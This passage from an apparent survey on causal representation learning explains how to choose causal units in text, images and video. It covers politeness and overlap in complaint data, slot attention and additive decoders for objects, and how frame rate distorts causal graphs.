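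More of this information is available inside the model. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) labelled a step important if the model could not reach the right answer without it. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity during a step predicted the label at least 80% of the time, while a separate language model that read the text did so at most 60% of the time. The labelling method also used the model's internals, which may have inflated the classifier's accuracy, although the researchers ran a control with other labels. The classifier's accuracy dropped by 10–20% when the model processed the step without the preceding text, so even a whole sentence does not contain everything that determines its role.

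Scoring sentences separately can also bring back the negation problem. In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) train agents to predict only the useful parts of what they retrieve. They split documents into single sentences and keep those that, on their own, make the agent's actual next response most likely. Two sentences that are useful only together could both score low and be dropped.

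Some causes are spread across many sentences, so no single sentence captures them. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought that adopted this answer without mentioning the hint, then pasted longer and longer openings of each into a prompt without the hint. As the openings grew, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no sudden jump at any one sentence. A search for a single responsible sentence would probably have found nothing, because the hint had biased many small decisions throughout the reasoning.

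### Whole documents

An intervention on a document gives the reader one exact text instead of another. A charity that wants to know which of two letters raises more money can send each to a few thousand people chosen at random, without a theory of what the letters mean. But it won't learn from the result which part of the better letter made the difference, or what to expect from a third letter.

Without an experiment, we usually can't compare the effects of even two letters. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, consider an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. The university has years of descriptions and enrolment figures, but almost no description appears twice, so there is no group of courses sharing a description from which to estimate its effect. Knowing the best description would be of little use anyway, because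 nobody wants every course to have the same one. The instructor needs to know which features of a description raise enrolment, and which of those a statistics course can adopt without changing its subject.

### Attributes, and why adjusting for the whole text fails

An attribute is a function of the whole text, such as its tone or whether it mentions military service. Changing it means rewriting the text so that the attribute changes and everything else that affects the outcome stays the same. This is the unit for practical advice, such as whether to complain politely. Like "raise total cholesterol", "make it polite" is ambiguous until someone specifies the rewrites. (Features found by sparse autoencoders, covered in "Reading causal variables from a pretrained network's embeddings", are another source of attributes, and when the attribute belongs to the outcome, Park and Zhou's effects on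 events apply directly.)

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, studied politeness in complaints to a US consumer finance regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than rude ones to receive a response within 15 days. This may be because polite and rude customers complain about different things, some of which take longer to sort out, rather than because politeness itself delays a response. Nobody can list every aspect of a complaint that matters, so an analyst might try to adjust for all of them at once by including an embedding of the whole text.

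Adjusting for the embedding is a problem because it also contains the politeness. To adjust for a variable, we compare polite and rude complaints that have the same value of it, so both kinds must exist at every value, a requirement called overlap. Fixing the whole text also fixes its tone, so the probability that it is polite is either 0 or 1, and overlap fails.

Inverse-probability weighting becomes unreliable when very few complaints of a given kind are polite. If p is the probability that a complaint with given features is polite, each polite complaint gets the weight 1/p and each rude one gets 1/(1 − p). Suppose that 80 of 100 mortgage complaints are polite. The polite ones each get 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the rude ones 1/0.2 = 5, so each group counts as 100 complaints and the comparison is fair. With p = 0.001, a polite complaint gets a weight of 1,000. If there is only one, the estimated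 rate of timely answers to polite complaints of its kind is 100% if the bank answered it in time and 0% if it didn't. With p = 0, there are no polite complaints to weight.

If a classifier estimates p from the embedding, it gives nearly every polite complaint a p of 0.999 and nearly every rude one 0.001, so nearly every weight is 1/0.999, or about 1. The weighted comparison is then practically the same as the raw one and adjusts for practically nothing. If the classifier mistakes one polite complaint in 1,000 for a rude one and gives it a p of 0.001, that complaint gets a weight of 1,000, as much as the other 999 put together. A better classifier makes both problems worse because it moves p closer to 0 or 1.

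### Adjusting for less than the whole text

What the analysis needs is a summary of the text that keeps the confounding aspects, such as topic, and loses the tone. Gui and Veitch use two numbers for each text x:

η(x) = (expected outcome if x counts as rude, expected outcome if x counts as polite).

They train a language model to predict both, then estimate the probability of politeness from the two numbers alone. A polite and a rude complaint about the same kind of mortgage problem may both have the pair (0.5, 0.7). The pair doesn't show which complaint is polite, so the two can be compared. With this adjustment, politeness raised the chance of a timely response by 20 percentage points (95% interval 17 to 23), whereas the raw difference was negative.

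The method assumes that the text contains every common cause of the tone and the outcome, and that readers perceive the tone the writer intended. It also assumes that overlap holds after the part of the text that depends only on tone is discarded. It measures only the effect that runs through that discarded part, and it holds fixed any wording that tone and topic shape together.

The 20 points may be less certain than the interval suggests. Gui and Veitch also tested their method on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect. Their 95% intervals contained it only 57% to 87% of the time. Intervals from a simpler method, which used the predicted outcomes without the weights, contained it 0% to 2% of the time.

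Two predicted outcomes can still reveal the treatment, because a network that has learned to recognise polite texts may give them pairs of predictions that no rude text gets. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this problem to a common training method, also used by Gui and Veitch, that teaches the network to predict the treatment along with the outcome. Imai and Nakamura instead start by having an open language model write the texts, or repeat existing texts word for word, and recording its internal representation as it does so. If the model always produces the same text from the same internal representation, the recorded representation contains all the information in the text.

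For that reason, adjusting for the recorded state directly would violate overlap again. Imai and Nakamura instead train a network to compress the state into a shorter vector, the "deconfounder", that helps predict the outcome with and without the attribute. They estimate the probability of the attribute from this vector only after training, so nothing in the training rewards the network for encoding the attribute. In practice, they record the state only at the last token, since that is the only position a left-to-right model computes from the whole text. They report that this approximation generally works well, but it could miss complicated confounding.

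Their main assumption is separability, which means that neither the attribute nor the confounding features can be a function of the other. For political candidates, this means that a biography could include or omit a military career without changing anything else that matters to voters. Having a language model write both versions doesn't guarantee this, because a model told to add a military career may also change other things that tend to go with one.

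They tested the method on an earlier experiment in which 1,886 people rated candidates' biographies on a scale from 0 to 100. The biographies went to respondents at random, but those with a military background also differed in education, family and length, so randomisation alone could not isolate the attribute. The results for military background were:

| Method | Estimated effect on the rating | 95% interval |
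|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura | +4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| Predicted outcomes only | −4.3 | −4.31 to −4.24 |
| Gui and Veitch | +45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

Nobody knows the true effect, but 46 points out of 100 is hard to believe. For the two older methods, all 5,291 estimated probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. Analysts often drop such extreme cases, which here would have left no data. The +4.9 is more plausible, though it depends on a crude definition of the attribute. A biography counted as military if it contained "military", "veteran" or "army", which would presumably include the biography of a Salvation Army volunteer.

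The method fails when separability fails. In a simulation, Imai and Nakamura defined the attribute and the confounder by two topics that shared words such as "college", "senator" and "elected". Every method they tried gave biased estimates, and the bias grew as the confounding got stronger. With their own method, estimated probabilities close to 0 were a sign of the problem, so plotting them is an easy check. A more direct check is to have a person or a language model rewrite texts so that only the attribute changes, collect new ratings and see whether the estimate stays about the same.

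Wibisono and Wang avoid the problem by building overlap into the definition of the attribute. They give each text a score between ε and 1 − ε for how strongly it shows a feature. For formality, the score could be the share of raters who would call the text formal. Turning the feature on means shifting the mix of texts towards high scores rather than setting any text to "formal". If ε is 0.1, even the most casual description has at least a one-in-ten chance of counting as formal, so no weight can exceed 10.

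The method then separates content from style, to keep the advice usable, and searches only the style for the feature with the largest effect, so nobody has to name that feature in advance. The analysis still has to adjust for everything outside the text that influences both the description and enrolment, such as the subject and the instructor. The university also learns only what would happen if descriptions in general became more formal, which may not be what happens when one instructor rewrites one paragraph.

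## Choosing the unit for images

Text is already divided into words, but an image's pixel grid doesn't follow the boundaries of the things in the scene, so anyone who wants causal variables has to choose the units. The main candidates are pixels, patches (small squares of pixels), objects, and attributes of the whole scene, such as its lighting. As with text, a useful unit is one that someone could change on its own, with a definite effect.

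### Pixels and patches

Suppose a red ball appears in a photo as a disc 40 pixels across, covering about 1,260 pixels. If someone moves the ball one diameter to the right, about 2,500 pixels change together as the old disc takes on the colour of the table and the new one turns red. No ordinary event in the scene changes just one of them. A pixel also records a fixed place in the picture, which may show the ball now and the table a moment later, so "this pixel is red" has no definite effect on anything on the table. Pixels are reasonable variables only when the image itself is the cause, as when a viewer reacts to it.

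Patches have the same weakness. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, cuts the image into squares and computes an embedding for each. A 224-by-224-pixel image might give 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The ball touches around ten of these, and different ones after it moves.

Patches suit questions about what a network's output depends on, much as tokens do for text. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the patch embeddings of a model that answers questions about images. In one case, the model said that an elderly person with a walking frame was sitting, and features for "chair" and "sitting" were active. Deleting those features changed the answer to "standing". This is good evidence about that one answer, but the paper has only three such cases. The paper also shows two difficulties with small units. First,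 a feature that is fully active in 4 of 196 patches averages only 0.02 over the image, so the researchers weighted each patch by how strongly the model attended to it. Second, a deleted concept can reappear through a related feature, so they had to delete features in groups.

### How slot attention finds objects

Objects are better candidates, because someone can pick up a ball and leave the rest of the scene alone. The standard way to divide an image into objects without labels is slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A slot is a vector that the network reserves for one object. The method has five steps:

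1. An encoder turns the image into feature vectors, one for each location.
2. The slots start at random values.
3. The network computes a score M_ij for how well location i matches slot j, and converts the scores into shares: a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il). The shares at each location add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can gain a location only if others lose it.
4. Each slot receives the average of the features, weighted by its shares, and a small network uses this average to update the slot. Steps 3 and 4 run three times.
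5. A decoder draws each slot separately, as a colour image and a mask. The masks also add up to 1 at each pixel, and they determine how the separate images combine into one. Training reduces the squared difference between this image and the original.

In a toy version that shows how the slots separate, half the locations are red (+1), half are blue (−1), and two slots start at 0.3 and −0.1. The score is 3 × feature × slot, and each slot's new value is the average of the features weighted by its shares, with no learned update. A red location scores 0.9 with the first slot and −0.3 with the second, so softmax gives the first slot 77% of it. By symmetry, the first slot gets 23% of each blue location, so its new value is 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54, and the second slot moves to −0.54. The first slot's share of each red location rises to 96% in the next round and 99.6% in the one after. The starting values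 have to differ because two identical slots would each keep a 50% share of every location.

The slots tend to find objects even though the training objective has no term for them. This happens because no slot can hold the whole image, and the parts of one object are presumably easier to describe together than parts of several. On simulated scenes with up to six simple solids, the masks scored 98.8 out of 100 for agreement with the true objects, excluding the background. On another dataset, one training run in five divided the image into stripes instead. That run's reconstruction error was much higher, so the failure was easy to notice.

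### Two identical balls

Two identical balls sit on a plain table, A at +1 and B at −1 on a line through the centre, and a camera films them from above as both travel half a turn around the centre. The last frame is the same as the first, but the positions of A and B have changed from (+1, −1) to (−1, +1). The mixing function maps two different settings of the variables to the same image, so it is not injective.

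An encoder with fixed coordinates, in which A's position always comes first, has to output (+1, −1) for the first frame. The last frame is the same image, so it must get the same output. But if the encoder followed each ball smoothly, it would end at (−1, +1), so its output must jump somewhere along the way. An encoder that always lists the ball further to the right first will jump at a quarter turn, when the first entry switches from the ball at the top of the picture to the one at the bottom. Another ordering rule would only change where the jump happens. The encoder could avoid the jump by recording the midpoint of the balls and the distance between them, but changing the midpoint would then move both balls.

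*Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) gives the general argument and shows why it matters for training. Many methods learn from pairs of images taken before and after someone changes one variable. Suppose the ball at +1 is moved to +1.5. If the encoder lists the balls in the same order both times, its output goes from (+1, −1) to (+1.5, −1), and one coordinate has changed. If it switches the order, the output goes to (−1, +1.5), so both coordinates seem to have changed, by −2 and +2.5.

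Their solution is to treat the slots as an unordered set and to match them between the two images. For a nudge of 0.5, the method adds 0.5 to each position before the nudge and compares the result with each position after it. Starting from +1, the gaps are 0 and 2.5. Starting from −1, they are 2 and 0.5. The smallest gap identifies the ball that moved. In their main experiments the size of the nudge was also unknown. The table gives the average correlation between true positions and learned coordinates for flat shapes:

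| Number of shapes | Ordinary encoder | Ordinary encoder, each shape with its own colour | Slots with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the middle column, each shape has its own colour, which makes the mixing function injective. The same ordinary encoder then works, so the failure came from the interchangeable shapes and not from a weak network. The slot method also needs fewer nudges, because it applies one encoder to every object and a nudge to any ball improves the coordinates for all of them.

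Unordered slots still mix the properties within each slot. On three-dimensional shapes with five properties each, the main directions of variation in plain slots scored 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.89 to 0.92 after training on the nudges. These scenes had at most four objects and plain backgrounds.

Slots also don't identify which ball is which across images. If two balls look identical, it is impossible to tell from two photos whether they swapped places in between. This doesn't matter if the balls are interchangeable, but if one is heavier, the effect of a push depends on which ball is pushed. A planner in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) initializes each frame's slots from the previous frame's, which helps only if there is a previous frame (see "Choosing the unit for video").

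### When additive decoders recover objects

Slot attention was an empirical success before anyone could say when it should work. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) supply part of an explanation in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. They study decoders that draw each object separately and add up the results:

f(z) = Σ_B f^(B)(z_B),

where the block z_B holds the variables of one object.

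To see why addition helps, let a and b be the heights of two balls, so that each pixel has the value f₁(a) + f₂(b). Suppose the learned coordinates s and t are entangled, with a = s + t and b = s − t. An additive decoder for s and t requires that the effect of s on a pixel not depend on t. In terms of derivatives, that means

f₁″(s + t) − f₂″(s − t) = 0.

At a pixel that only ball A reaches, f₂″ is 0, but f₁″ is not always 0 because the pixel changes abruptly as the ball's edge passes and hardly at all otherwise. The entangled coordinates therefore cannot rebuild the images. If f₁ and f₂ were linear, f₁″ and f₂″ would both be 0, and the entangled coordinates could rebuild the images as well as the true ones.

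The theorem requires a stronger form of this nonlinearity. It also requires that the true images are additive, that an additive decoder reconstructs them perfectly, that the block decoders are injective, and that the range of scenes in the training data is connected. If the balls were always both low or both high, with nothing in between, a block could hold ball A in the low scenes and ball B in the high ones. Under these conditions, each learned block is an invertible function of one object's variables. The variables may be statistically dependent, and the theorem requires no interventions. A ball's horizontal and vertical position can still be mixed within its block ("Reading causal variables from a pretrained network's embeddings" covers which such changes are harmless).

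In tests with two coloured balls moving in two dimensions, the additive decoder's blocks matched the true ones with a score of 92.2 out of 100, compared with 53.9 for an ordinary decoder. Both decoders nevertheless had very small reconstruction errors. In a simpler test, the additive decoder could generate images with both balls in the upper half, a combination missing from its training data.

How far this explains slot attention is unclear. Slot attention's decoder is not additive, because its masks must add up to 1 at each pixel, which makes each slot's contribution depend on the others. The theorem also does not cover indistinguishable objects. Nor does it cover occlusion, because a ball that hides another changes what the hidden ball adds to the image. Lachapelle and colleagues removed all images with occlusion from the two-dimensional test, but few photographs of a kitchen are free of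 it.

### Slots in cluttered scenes

Learned slots did poorly in an early test on realistic scenes. *Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of image pairs from simulated homes, taken before and after an action such as opening or breaking something. The network had to name the action, including for kinds of objects that were absent from training.

| What the network used | Accuracy, familiar objects | Accuracy, new objects |
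|---|---|---|
| Features of the whole image | 83% | 30% |
| The same, with a true mask of the changed object | 90% | 42% |
| Learned slots, matched between images | 66% | 21% |

The benchmark's true mask covered only the object that the action had changed, so it also gave the network the location of the change, and some of the gain may have come from that. This weakens the common reading of the results as support for object units when the objects can be found. The comparison also put slots at a disadvantage, because the slot encoder stayed frozen while the whole-image network trained on the task. Liu and colleagues write that it remains unclear when objects can count as causal variables.

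Slots have improved since then, mainly because newer methods start from the features of large pretrained networks. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) compare old and new methods on COCO, a collection of everyday photos. For each true object, they take the best-fitting learned mask and divide the area the two share by the total area they cover. The average was 17.2% for the original slot attention, 32.3% for DINOSAUR, which rebuilds pretrained features instead of pixels, and 35.0% for a later method called SPOT. Even 35% is low, since a mask of the same size as the object gets that score by covering about half of it.

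Several slots often share one object. When the researchers tried to remove an object from a simulated scene by deleting its slot, parts of it remained because other slots also represented them. Setting that slot was therefore not an intervention on the object. Merging slots whose attention maps overlap raised DINOSAUR's score on another photo collection from 44.0% to 47.8%.

*Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (Nguyen, Takida and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related fault in a system that could redraw a photo from all its slots but could not draw a recognisable object from one slot. Nguyen and colleagues added "register" slots with no content of their own to absorb leftover attention, and trained each image's object slots to match that image better than mismatched slots did. On COCO this raised a common score, the foreground adjusted Rand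 index, by 6.1 points. Chatzisavvas and colleagues refuse to report that score because it favours masks that lump objects together, and merging alone raised it from 32 to 64 on one dataset. The gain of 3.9 points in best overlap that Nguyen and colleagues report on the other photo collection is better evidence.

Better masks may also help with planning. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, using a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. They saved a slot encoder at several points in its training and built a planner on each version. Planning success rose almost in step with the Rand index (correlation 0.96) until both levelled off. The later versions had also trained for longer, so something other than cleaner masks could have contributed. When the researchers changed the objects' appearance, a planner that used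 patch features from a pretrained network did nearly as well as the slot planner, so planning well doesn't require good slots.

### When the object is the wrong unit

Lighting is a property of the scene rather than of any single object. Dimming a lamp changes every object slot at once, so a model with only object slots would record one intervention as many separate ones. *Causal Triplet* therefore has separate variables for the scene and for each object.

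A network may fail to isolate the lamp even when the lamp has its own block. A lamp multiplies the brightness of everything it lights, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as an additive decoder requires. But the lamp then shifts the log brightness of every pixel by the same amount, which violates the nonlinearity condition. The network could learn a "lamp" variable equal to the true lamp setting minus the ball's height and still reconstruct every image perfectly, because the ball's decoder could add the height back equally to every pixel.

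Shadows look like objects in a segmentation mask, but nobody can move a shadow without moving the ball or the lamp. A slot for the shadow is therefore a useful record of the lamp's position but a poor target for intervention. Shadows also break additivity. If the bare table has brightness 100 and either ball's shadow reduces it to 60, adding the two reductions predicts 20 where the shadows overlap. With a single lamp, the true value is still 60, because one ball already blocks the lamp's light there.

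Slot attention has trouble when several sources add up in the same place, as when a reflection in a window adds to the scene behind the glass. *When Attention Collapses* (2026) examines such inputs. Slots compete for locations but not for what each source contributes, so two slots can both represent the stronger source and leave the weaker one without a slot, and extra capacity does not fix this.

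Fluids have no fixed number of parts. Water poured from a jug may be one body, then a stream and twenty drops, then one body again. For predicting whether a glass will overflow, the volume of water in it is a better variable than a list of drops. Solid things can also need several levels at once. The right unit may be the flock when a farmer moves sheep through a gate, but the single sheep when a vet examines one. *HSA* (2026) trains slots for the background, categories and individual objects together, using category masks for a tenth of the training images.

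Contact is a relation between objects. The speed of a ball after a collision depends on both balls, so no single slot contains the mechanism, and a model has to compute the speed from two slots. The model also needs the objects' exact shapes, because shape affects how an object responds to a push. When Nazirjonov and colleagues changed an object's shape, every planner they tested failed.

The background is whatever the other slots don't cover. In a robot task from *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026), seven slots divide 196 patches. One slot covers 122 patches of table, while smaller ones cover the cube and the goal. This division is sensible as long as the table doesn't move. If the robot can also open a drawer in the table, the drawer needs its own variable, even if it changes very little of the image.

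### Parts that move separately

A robot arm is one object, but its causal variables are the angles of its joints, each of which a motor can set. One slot for the whole arm is too coarse. Dividing the image into arm segments doesn't work either, because turning the shoulder moves every segment after it, and no region of the image corresponds to just one joint angle.

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) defines the unit by which variables the interventions target, instead of by regions of the image. The data come from several environments, each with its own intervention. An intervention may affect several variables, and the method doesn't require knowing which ones. The "active block" consists of all the variables that at least one intervention targets.

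The method compares the slope of the log probability density with respect to each variable across environments. Suppose a joint angle z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and an intervention moves the mean to 1. The slope changes from −z to 1 − z, a difference of 1. The difference is 0 for any joint that the intervention leaves alone and that has no effect on the altered joint. The non-zero differences therefore show which variables belong to the block. The theorem guarantees that the method recovers the block up to an invertible function if no variable outside the block causes one inside it, and if the differences vary enough between environments to cover every direction within the block. It also assumes perfect reconstruction, independent samples and a known number of variables.

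The researchers tested the approach on a simulated arm with six joints, using images from two cameras so that every pose was visible. Their first experiment met stricter conditions, with paired interventions on one joint at a time, which let them try to recover each angle separately. The average squared error over the six joints was 0.105 square radians, or a typical error of about 19 degrees. A supervised method had an error of 0.153 with labels for 1% of the data, 0.081 with 5% and 0.006 with all of it. Acartürk and colleagues call their result comparable to the 5% version, which is a little generous because theirs was worse on four of the six joints. They trained without labels but used 1,000 samples with known angles to convert the learned coordinates into radians.

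The second experiment used continuous videos in which the arm moved towards a goal. The theorem no longer applied, because each environment favoured movement in one joint but the others moved too, and successive frames were far from independent. The network had 32 coordinates for six angles. The coordinates reserved for the active block explained 23% of the variation in the true variables without the block penalty and 61% with it. But the share explained by all 32 coordinates together fell from 77% to 67% when the penalty was added, so a robot that can read its pose from any of the coordinates would do better without it. Even with the penalty, an engineer who wants to change only the elbow angle still has to find the elbow within the block.

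## Choosing the unit for video

A photo of a robot arm shows the angle of its elbow but not whether the elbow is opening or closing. Seeing that takes several frames of video, so anyone working with video has to choose how much time one variable covers as well as how much of the picture. The usual choices are a single frame, a short window of frames, an object tracked through the video, and an event such as a collision.

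### Frames, windows, objects and events

A single frame is enough for anything a still can show, such as where a ball is or whether two ants are touching. Speed requires a window of at least two frames, and longer windows measure it more accurately unless the speed changes within them. A ball rolling at 30 centimetres a second, filmed at 30 frames a second with pixels one millimetre wide, moves 10 pixels between frames. If each measured position can be off by one pixel, the speed calculated from neighbouring frames can be off by 20%, and the speed calculated from frames ten apart by only 2%. But a window centred on a collision that sends a resting ball off at 40 centimetres a second gives an average speed of 20, which is wrong both before and after the collision.

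A ball's mass stays the same from frame to frame, so the natural unit for mass is the tracked object, which is also what someone can pick up or swap. The tracker has to keep following each ball when it passes behind another. Mixing up two balls is worse than losing track of one, because the model then assigns one ball's mass to the other.

Events suit questions about whether or how often something happens. For example, lifting a ball out of the way can prevent a collision. Counting events requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins, and a change in their total duration can come from more events or longer ones. If a treatment makes ants groom a nestmate for 20 seconds longer in total, they may have added twenty one-second bouts or extended one bout by 20 seconds.

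### How the frame rate changes the causal graph

Even with the right objects, a low frame rate can make an indirect cause look direct. Take three quantities, X, Y and Z, that a camera records in every frame. X is fresh noise, so its value in one frame is unrelated to its value in any other. The other two follow

Y(t) = 0.8 X(t−1) + noise

Z(t) = 0.5 Y(t−1) + noise.

X affects Y one frame later, and Y affects Z one frame after that. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

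Z(t) = 0.4 X(t−2) + noise,

where the noise now includes Y's noise as well.

Suppose someone keeps only every second frame. X still predicts Z, because X(t−2) is in the kept frame just before t. But Y(t−1), which carried the whole effect, was in a deleted frame. The remaining values of Y are unrelated to all other remaining values, because each depends on a deleted X and affects a deleted Z. An analyst would draw an arrow from X to Z and leave Y unconnected, and a longer film at the same frame rate would make the analyst more confident in that graph.

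This graph is valid for brief interventions at the kept frames but not for sustained ones. If someone sets Y in a single kept frame, Z changes only in the next frame, which is missing, so the graph correctly predicts no change in the kept frames. If someone holds Y at 0 throughout, X stops affecting Z, but the graph still predicts an effect of 0.4. Keeping only every third frame also removes the association between X and Z, so all three quantities look unrelated.

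Slow sampling can also make a delayed effect look instantaneous. Most quantities in a film persist from frame to frame, so suppose X(t) = 0.9 X(t−1) + noise, the equation for Y is unchanged, and only every tenth frame is kept. The value of X that affected Y(t) is missing, but X(t), one frame later, is close to it. A regression of Y on X then gives a coefficient of about 0.70 for X in the same frame and 0.07 for X in the previous kept frame. Averaging has a similar effect even when X is independent from frame to frame. With averages over ten frames, nine of the ten X values that affect a window's Y values lie in the same window, so the coefficients are 0.72 for that window and 0.08 for the previous one.

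When a cause and its effect appear in the same frame, their order can't show which is which. CITRIS and BISCUIT, two methods for learning causal variables from image sequences, assume that variables affect one another only from one frame to the next (see "Checking whether the data can determine the variables"). The time between frames therefore has to be short compared with the time the quickest effect that matters takes to appear. But if the frame rate is very high, so little changes between frames that a network can predict the next frame well by copying the last one.

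### Causes that do not show in a frame

Mass is not visible in any frame of a video, however many frames there are. In *Identifiability Without Gaussianity*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) argue that world models (networks that predict how a scene will change) therefore cannot recover mass if they are built on pixels. Their computer-checked proof uses two states, z and z′, that produce the same frame, so g(z) = g(z′). Anything a model computes from that frame is the same for both states, so if they lead to different futures, the model's prediction is wrong for at least one of them.

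This is correct for a single frame, in which a 100-gram ball can look exactly like a 400-gram one. But Dobrin and Chmiel apply the conclusion to video generators and models with memory, which receive many frames. If W is the law that takes the scene from one frame to the next, such a model receives

g(z), g(W(z)), g(W(W(z))), …

Two states that look the same in the first frame may look different in a later one. The 100-gram and 400-gram balls, for example, leave the same collision at different speeds.

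A sequence can reveal a hidden variable if changing that variable would change some frame in a way that no change in the other unknowns could reproduce. A film of a collision therefore reveals the ratio of the two masses but not the individual masses. A record of the forces can supply those. If a robot pushes a ball with a force of 0.1 newtons, and the film shows the ball accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared, its mass is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 kilograms.

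Measurement error limits what can be learned from a real film. When a ball moving at 30 centimetres a second sends a resting ball off at 40, the ratio of the struck ball's mass to the other's is 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5. If the struck ball's speed is uncertain by 5%, and so could be anywhere from 38 to 42, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.58, an error of about 15%.

Dobrin and Chmiel add that any linear rendering with more hidden variables than pixels must lose some of them. This is true but rarely relevant, since a scene usually has far fewer variables than a frame has pixels. Mass is missing from a still because it doesn't affect the light, and more pixels wouldn't change that. Their alternative, developed at the company ARYA Labs, applies known physical laws to variables such as mass and velocity. But it takes those variables as input, so someone must first map the film to them.

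Networks do use information spread across frames. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a model that builds separate representations of objects, their motion and their interactions from the features of V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video network. The researchers tested it on Physion++, a set of simulated scenes whose outcomes depend on properties such as mass and friction. When they replaced the features at every time step with their average over time, the model's AUROC for predicting the outcome fell from 0.79 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Some of this drop may have occurred because the model had never seen averaged features in training. The researchers also read speed, distance and contact from the model's representations but did not report trying to read mass, so it is unclear whether the model had recovered mass or only cues correlated with it.

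A smooth video is not evidence that an object's mass stays constant either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, distinguishes coherence between frames from consistency of the world they depict. A generated ball can move smoothly but behave as if it were heavy in one collision and light in the next.

### Hiding whole objects during training

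Collisions are rare, and a ball that isn't colliding mostly keeps rolling. A network can therefore predict most frames by extending each object's own path, without learning how objects affect one another. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, make this shortcut harder by hiding whole objects during training:

1. A frozen pretrained encoder turns each frame into slots, one for each object.
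2. For a few objects, the method hides the slot in every past frame except the earliest. It keeps the earliest one because slots have no fixed order, so the network needs some way to know which object is missing.
3. A transformer receives what remains and predicts the hidden past slots and all the future slots. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual slots, and the network never has to draw pixels.

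If ball A is hidden and ball B suddenly starts to move, the network can reduce its error by placing A next to B at that moment. After training, the network receives every object's past and predicts only the future.

One test used CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. The counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if an object had not been there. The table gives the share of these that a separate network answered correctly using the predicted slots. VideoSAUR and SAVi are slot encoders for video, and both used seven slots per scene.

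| Objects hidden in training | Correct with VideoSAUR slots | Correct with SAVi slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 34.1% |

Hiding objects clearly helped, but the best number to hide depended on the encoder, and the SAVi version did worse with four objects hidden than with none. The isolated peak at two hidden objects suggests that some of the variation is due to chance.

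In the other test, a planning task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. With ordinary training on slots, the planner succeeded 76.0% of the time, and hiding one object raised this to 88.7%. A planner that used patch features reached 91.3%, but it needed about a hundred times as many input numbers and took 5,763 seconds to evaluate 50 attempts, compared with 673 seconds for the slot planner.

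Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the name "Causal-JEPA" overstates what the method does. They use "causal" for predictions that run from past to future and stay stable when objects are hidden, and they do not claim to identify causes. Hiding a slot changes the network's input, but the ball it represents stays on the table and keeps hitting things. The network also learns to use any information that helps it predict the hidden slot. If a magnet under the table moves two balls together, each ball's path helps to predict the other's, even though neither affects the other.

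### Keeping hold of an object

All of this assumes that a slot stays with the same object from frame to frame. Most video methods pass the slots from each frame to the next and add training terms that reward consistency. In *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) found that much of the difficulty in keeping slots consistent comes from the decoder. If a decoder rebuilds a frame from the slots alone, each slot has to store its object's position, which becomes outdated when the object moves. Their decoder also receives features of the current frame, so a slot can store what its object looks like and the decoder can work out where the object is.

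The researchers computed slots from the first frame of each video and reused them for the next 36. The overlap between learned and true masks fell by only 1.4%, compared with 14.7% and 19.5% for two decoders that received only the slots. On YouTube-VIS, a collection of everyday videos, a model trained on single images reached an average best overlap of 62.8% when the slots were updated at each frame. The previous best was 41.5%. An older video method reached 59.8% once the researchers gave it the same kind of decoder, so the decoder probably accounts for most of the gain.

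These slots are good for finding an object again but incomplete as causal variables. A ball's position determines what it will hit, and that information is now mostly in the decoder's attention rather than in the slot. Sabri and colleagues also report that the method can confuse identical objects. Telling apart two balls that look the same but differ in mass would require a tracker that uses their motion.

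*Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* offers some evidence that predictions can depend on the right object. On Physion++, masking the relevant object's slot lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 63.3%, while masking an irrelevant slot lowered it only to 70.9%. The evidence for interactions is weak, because removing an unrelated pair's representation had almost the same effect as removing that of the pair that touched. On CLEVRER, the AUROC for detecting contact fell from 0.963 to 0.952 without the unrelated pair and to 0.949 without the touching pair. The model did not discover these units by itself, since its training used labels for objects, motion and contacts.

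### From ant videos to a treatment effect

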